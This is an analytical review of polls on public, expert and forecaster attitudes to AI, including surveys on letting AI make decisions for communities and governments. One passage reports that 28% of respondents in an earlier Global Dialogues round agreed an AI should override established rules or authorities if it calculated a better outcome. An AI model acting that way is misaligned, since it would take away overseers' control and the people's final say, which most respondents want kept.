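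Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI doing so autonomously. In researchers' terms, more Americans fear the people who control AI than misaligned goals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked people to choose the larger of two worries.

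Many Americans also want AI development to slow down, though how drastic their answers are depends on the options pollsters offer. When *Politico* asked whether to pause or continue, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC normally recruits its panel at random, so its figure deserves more weight than *Politico*'s.

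All of these polls came after a summer of alarming news about AI agents, and after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development. About half of respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The news could have raised the figures on extinction, but it hardly changed people's expectations for their own lives. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good and 34% said the reverse, nearly the same shares as in March.

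### Differences between countries

Two surveys from September 2026, each covering 37 countries, seem to contradict each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

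People can be optimistic about AI in daily life and pessimistic about its effect on jobs. An accountant, for example, may enjoy using AI and still expect it to reduce the number of accounting jobs. Gallup's result on daily life also leaves out people who had not heard of AI. Gallup and Pew both found the most worry in rich or Western countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in the West, and TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* reports that the United States was the third most pessimistic country in Pew's survey on jobs.

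Pew Research Center asked adults in different countries the same question about AI in 2025, and the answers varied widely. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. But no country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited, and in many countries the largest group felt both emotions equally.

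The Melbourne and KPMG study found a consistent difference between what it called advanced and emerging economies:

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Use AI regularly and on purpose | 58% | 80% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | About half | About three-quarters |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 38% | About half |

People in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had the most consistently positive attitudes. Across all 47 countries surveyed, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried about it, which means many must have been both.

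Researchers have offered several explanations for this difference, and most of them explain only part of it.

National income might explain why some countries are more pessimistic about AI than others. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes richer countries as consistently more pessimistic, but also notes that the optimistic countries have little in common. South Korea and Israel are rich and relatively unworried, while Brazil is much poorer and as worried as Australia. The Melbourne study classes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as "emerging", although both are rich.

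Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies more than it offers people elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful in a village far from a doctor than in a city with many. But within each country, richer and better-educated people are usually keener on AI, whereas one might expect the people with the fewest services to be the most hopeful if this were the main reason for greater hope in emerging economies. Poorer people may have the most to gain from AI but less access to it, though the surveys don't test this.

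Age explains little. Emerging economies have younger populations, but the difference remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education.

The samples may exaggerate the difference. In poorer countries, the people whom international online surveys can reach tend to be more urban and better off than those who are offline. Adjusting for education does not fully correct this, because a graduate in Lagos with a fast connection may differ from one without. The same caution applies to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, which reports an annual survey of 32 countries. On average, 54% of people said that AI had changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected it to have a greater effect in the next three to five. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pew interviews people in India face to face and still finds little concern there. India's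 figure may be low partly because some people gave no answer. In several countries, Pew found that people who were online less often were less likely to respond.

Confidence in whoever governs AI may matter more than any of these. People in emerging economies were more likely to think existing rules were adequate and that companies would use AI in the public interest. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of Americans. Quinnipiac found that only 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks the state and big companies usually act decently has less reason to fear giving them a powerful tool. Liking AI could also lead people to see less need for strict rules. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to separate the two effects.

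People can also be optimistic about AI and still see it as a major problem. In a 2026 Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026).

### Specialists and forecasters

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States many of the same questions. Most of the experts were authors or speakers at AI conferences.

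| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
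| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |

The experts expected AI to improve hospitals and the economy, and they were far more hopeful than the public about nearly everything except elections, where they were almost as pessimistic. That exception matters here because elections are the only democratic institution in the table.

Knowledge is only one possible reason for the experts' optimism. People who dislike AI seldom make a career of it, and people who work in the field may profit from its success. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men expecting AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women.

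*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. These views are compatible, since a person can think that AI will probably go well and still consider a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe intolerable.

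Wording affects specialists' answers too. One group gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another group, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

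Skilled forecasters have been less pessimistic. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but no one can have a record of predicting human extinction.

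The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The specialists gave 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This error is a reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction, though it does not show that the estimate is wrong. All three studies came before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, so specialists and forecasters may answer differently today.

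The public seems to expect less capable AI than experts do, yet to worry about it more. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked experts, superforecasters and ordinary Americans the same questions about AI. In the early rounds, the experts generally expected faster progress than the public did.

### Which questions are about AGI

Most of these surveys are about AI that people already use, or leave them to decide what kind of AI to imagine.

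| Question | Kind of AI |
|---|---|
| Pew on concern and excitement | AI in daily life |
| Quinnipiac on harm and good | AI in day-to-day life |
| Gillespie and colleagues on trust | AI systems in general, including current chatbots |
| Pew on jobs over 20 years | Whatever AI exists in that period |
| Quinnipiac on human survival | "Future AI systems" |
| *Politico* on the destruction of humanity | "Advanced" AI |
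| Grace and colleagues on good and bad outcomes | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

Only the last question includes a definition close to AGI, and only researchers answered it. A teacher who tells Pew that she is mainly concerned may be thinking of pupils using chatbots to write their essays. She could still welcome an AI that was wiser than the officials who set education policy, or she might find that idea much worse than cheating. None of these questions would show which view she holds, though Blue Rose Research and Global Dialogues have asked people more directly about letting AI make decisions.

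## Surveys of whether people would let AI decide

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that collects public views on AI, runs a series of international online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the 2026 round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% said they would most like an AI to make their community's decisions.

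### What the 58% figure measures

The project's best-known result makes people sound much keener on AI. According to Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports this as 58% of people trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the survey didn't ask participants to choose between the two.

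These two ratings show that at least 30% of participants (58 − 28) trusted their chatbot but not officials. They don't show how many trusted the chatbot *more*, because we don't know how people who trusted both, or neither, would have ranked them. The 58% comes from a single round of about 1,050 people. The average over three rounds in 2025 was 50%, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*.

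*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes the 58% figure in a third way, as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. This is probably a mix-up, because the project's other reports put agreement with almost the same statement at 37% or 38%.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison between chatbots and politicians "apples-to-oranges", with good reason. A chatbot that helps you appeal against a parking fine only has to serve you, whereas a councillor has to decide where everybody may park, and a good one will sometimes act against your interests.

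### Help with decisions

In the 2026 round, the project asked participants how they would most like their community to handle its decisions. About half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4% chose a human who decides on their behalf, and 3.7% chose an AI that does so. If the same people answered this question and the one about representatives, at least 32.9% of participants (36.6% minus 3.7%) thought AI could decide better than their representatives but did not choose to have it decide for them. They make up about nine in ten of the 36.6% who thought AI could do better.

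Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, so their reluctance isn't only about AI. Taken literally, their answers would rule out most of what councils and parliaments do. People may like the idea of deciding for themselves but not want to spend their evenings at meetings, especially ones they think are pointless. Nearly half (48.7%) said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything.

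AI might encourage more people to take part in decisions. 77.2% of respondents said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household. But they were only stating an intention, and most users of the Habermolt website never revised anything their AI agents wrote for them. The Collective Intelligence Project itself warns that handing decisions to AI could become the default.

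When participants chose between help from AI and help from people, more of them chose AI in all four of these areas:

| Type of decision | Prefer help from AI | Prefer help from people |
|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administration | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Rules for online content | 40.9% | 22.2% |

They were less willing to let AI take their place. About 31% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 27% with AI representing those arguments, but fewer than 10% would send an AI to a meeting instead of going themselves. Only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by AI. A town that used something like the Habermas Machine would therefore be wise to put the final statement to a vote.

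### When AI is more accurate

The project asked respondents to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, to test whether people refuse to let AI decide only because they think it would decide badly. Even under that assumption, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

One popular reason for leaving decisions to humans was that humans have to live with them, whereas AI is unaffected. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with this. It resembles Estlund's objection that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule, but it can't be the whole reason, because people let judges pass sentences that the judges don't have to serve. Perhaps people also want somebody they can blame or vote out when a decision is wrong.

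The word "accurately" also fits this question poorly, because a rule about inheritance, for example, mostly reflects what people think is fair. Participants could accept that AI gets the facts right and still doubt that it would weigh their interests properly. So the result shows that better facts would not persuade most people to hand over lawmaking, but not how they would feel about an AI they believed to be wise, with good goals as well as good judgement.

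About a third of participants did not answer "never", far more than the 3.7% who wanted AI to decide for them. In an earlier round, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A sizeable minority therefore seems open to AI having real authority, though few choose this when they could have AI's help and still make the decision themselves.

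The 2026 round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. All had reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and they were more urban and more active online than most people. The project says the round is not a nationally representative poll, although it had earlier called its participants "a representative sample of the globe". In most countries, people who spend more time online worry less about AI, so the sample probably exaggerates willingness to use it. The 36.6% is therefore less reliable as a worldwide figure, but the reluctance to hand over decisions is more striking in such a sample.

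### Americans and the futures that AI companies promise

In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans about futures that AI companies would regard as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
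| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Blue Rose polled slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults, though not necessarily at random. Blue Rose Research (2026) says it ran earlier surveys on AI through online web panels, and Epoch AI (2025) describes a poll of 5,660 people that the firm adjusted to represent registered voters. If the November poll also used an opt-in panel, careless answers could have affected it. But careless answers pull results towards 50%, so they are unlikely to explain majorities of 65% or 70%.

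The wording of the questions is a bigger concern. Teslo's summary paraphrases them, and small changes in wording could greatly affect the answers. Respondents might take "run by superintelligent AI" to mean a machine that nobody can remove, or one that an elected parliament appoints and can dismiss. In an earlier survey, Blue Rose asked whether AI more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people", which at least offers both answers, and 17% chose beneficial.

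The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually argues against strict regulation of technology, thinks other questions in the firm's earlier work were loaded. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects to a question that made people choose between helping American workers and helping technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. It also notes that the earlier report tested which messages about AI would win votes for Democrats. These criticisms of the earlier report are reasonable. They don't show that the November questions had the same faults, but they are a reason to check the exact wording before relying on any one percentage.

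Teslo argues that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". The questions were about hopeful futures, not extinction, and most people still disliked those futures. She thinks people sense that they would lose the influence they now have through their jobs and place in institutions, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. She also points out that some AI developers put the chance of extinction above 10%, so the public is being asked to accept that risk for a future it doesn't want. If developers can't avoid such a future at the current speed, she sees a case for pausing.

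Her reading assumes that respondents believed the AI in these futures would serve people's interests. Someone who expects a superintelligence to have bad goals will reject a world run by one, whatever its makers promise. To separate that distrust from opposition to AI rule itself, a pollster would have to describe an AI that reliably served people's interests, check that respondents believed the description, and then ask whether they wanted it in charge.

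People may also object to how they expect the gains to be shared. A world without work sounds very different to someone who expects a generous income than to someone who expects to lose their house. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti draws on an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans and concludes that Americans want the gains from AI to be shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65% might accept a world without work on those terms, although others value work for more than the pay.

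The button question didn't offer the option of slowing AI down. When Quinnipiac let people choose between slowing AI down and stopping it, more chose to slow it down. A person could choose to stop AI when the only alternative is full speed, and to slow it down when that option is offered, without changing their opinion.

These objections do little to weaken the finding that 68% want humans to make all major decisions. But that finding is mainly evidence against delegating decisions to AI, and most proposals for improving institutions would have AI assist the people who decide, so it damages the hope for better government less than it seems to. A president who consults an excellent AI before deciding whether to close the schools is still making the decision.

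### Jobs, loans and parole

Americans are just as cautious about decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. About a third (34%) would let AI assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% thought AI should have no part in it.

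The last figure suggests that keeping a human in charge may not be enough to satisfy the public. In the Global Dialogues, AI assistance was popular because it gave participants more say in their community, but a job applicant gets no extra say when an employer uses AI to help judge her.

Using AI didn't remove these doubts. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of people used AI every day, and 48% of those daily users were worried about it. The survey used a non-random sample, adjusted to match the population, but polls by other organisations found similar doubts. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased ones. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press.

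### What people expect from governments that use AI

Whether people want their own government to use AI is a separate matter. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked about it in its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. The question was how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts answers from 6 to 10 as confident:

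| Expected outcome | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of its members, because the group would include anyone who gave the neutral answer, 5, to every question. For a typical outcome, as many as a quarter of people were neutral or said they didn't know.

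People were more hopeful about efficiency than about fairness, a sensible distinction after Robodebt, which sent out bills quickly but unlawfully. They were also divided over whether governments would maintain human oversight, with 37% confident and 36% not. Many people who want humans to keep the final say therefore don't expect their government to ensure this.

People who trusted their government were usually more hopeful about its use of AI, but high-trust countries were not consistently more hopeful than low-trust ones. In Norway and Estonia, for example, more than 40% of people had low confidence in government AI. Estonia is well known for its online public services, so being used to digital government doesn't seem to be enough to make people confident about AI.

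### European surveys since 2019

Some earlier European surveys suggested much more enthusiasm for replacing politicians. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. Diego Rubio, who ran the university's research centre on technology and government, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*

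Two years later, in IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. That is about double the earlier figure, but the question and the set of countries were different. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) describes the proposal as replacing *some* members of parliament, which a voter could support mainly to have fewer politicians. Opinion also varied widely by country, with 69% of people in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany against the idea.

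In IE University's 2024 survey, 79% of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people find jobs and 77% with AI managing city traffic, but they were more cautious about letting it decide who could receive welfare. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found the same pattern in Britain and Japan, where people were fairly open to AI doing routine administration but less so when decisions were complex or left room for discretion.

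In October 2025, IE University asked 3,010 adults in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% chose the AI, and that 81.2% would not let AI manage their personal finances.

The question about the boss is useful because it rules out mistakes as a reason for refusing. However, respondents might not have believed in a flawless AI, and the survey reports no "not sure" option. They may also have thought about what a human boss can do besides avoiding mistakes. For example, an employee who is late because her child is ill might hope for sympathy from a human boss but not expect it from an AI, even if a flawless AI would treat her just as kindly.

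The university writes new questions each year, so its surveys are weak evidence that Europeans wanted AI rulers in 2021 and changed their minds by 2025. Someone can prefer a human manager and also want fewer members of parliament. The respondents also come from online panels, so the results are better for showing how much answers depend on the question than for tracking opinion over time.

### How people can hold all these views

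A man might think his town council is useless and trust a chatbot because it helped him win an appeal against the council. He might also distrust the company that makes the chatbot, which he suspects of wanting his data, and be appalled if the council let the chatbot set his taxes. These views are consistent because each is about something different: how well the council does its job, whether the chatbot helps him, what the company wants, and who should have power over him.

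His low opinion of the council might make him want a machine to replace it, as Rubio suggested. But it could also make him object to the council *using* one, because he would expect the council to use it badly. This would explain why the OECD found more optimism about government AI among people who trust their government. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* describes a study of Britain and Japan with similar results. Trust in government strongly predicted support for AI in politics, and fear of AI was the best predictor of opposition. Politicians therefore can't assume that voters who have lost faith in them will welcome their use of AI.

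Many people share his view of the company. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. The wording of the questions accounts for some of the gap. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that people rated chatbots on whether they act in the user's best interests, and companies on whether they do what is right. A company could make a chatbot that serves its users well and still treat its workers or competitors badly.

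People in France now trust AI assistants more than politicians and members of the government, according to an Ipsos survey described in *Un sondage l'affirme* (Chauvin, 2026). In Britain, three in five people say they are not fans of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

People usually judge a chatbot by their own conversations with it, most of which are helpful and polite, but they know the company that makes it mainly from the news. Conversations can show users whether a chatbot is able to explain a tax form, but they are poor evidence of whether it would be fair to someone the user is in a dispute with. They can also be misleading, because people tend to rate a flattering chatbot as unbiased.

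Trusting the chatbot while distrusting its maker is also riskier than it feels, because the company can change the chatbot at any time. The man who won his appeal might not notice if the next version gave worse advice about complaints against AI companies. He can limit the damage by checking its advice and making the decision himself. If the chatbot set his taxes, he would have to rely on someone else to notice the change and reverse it.
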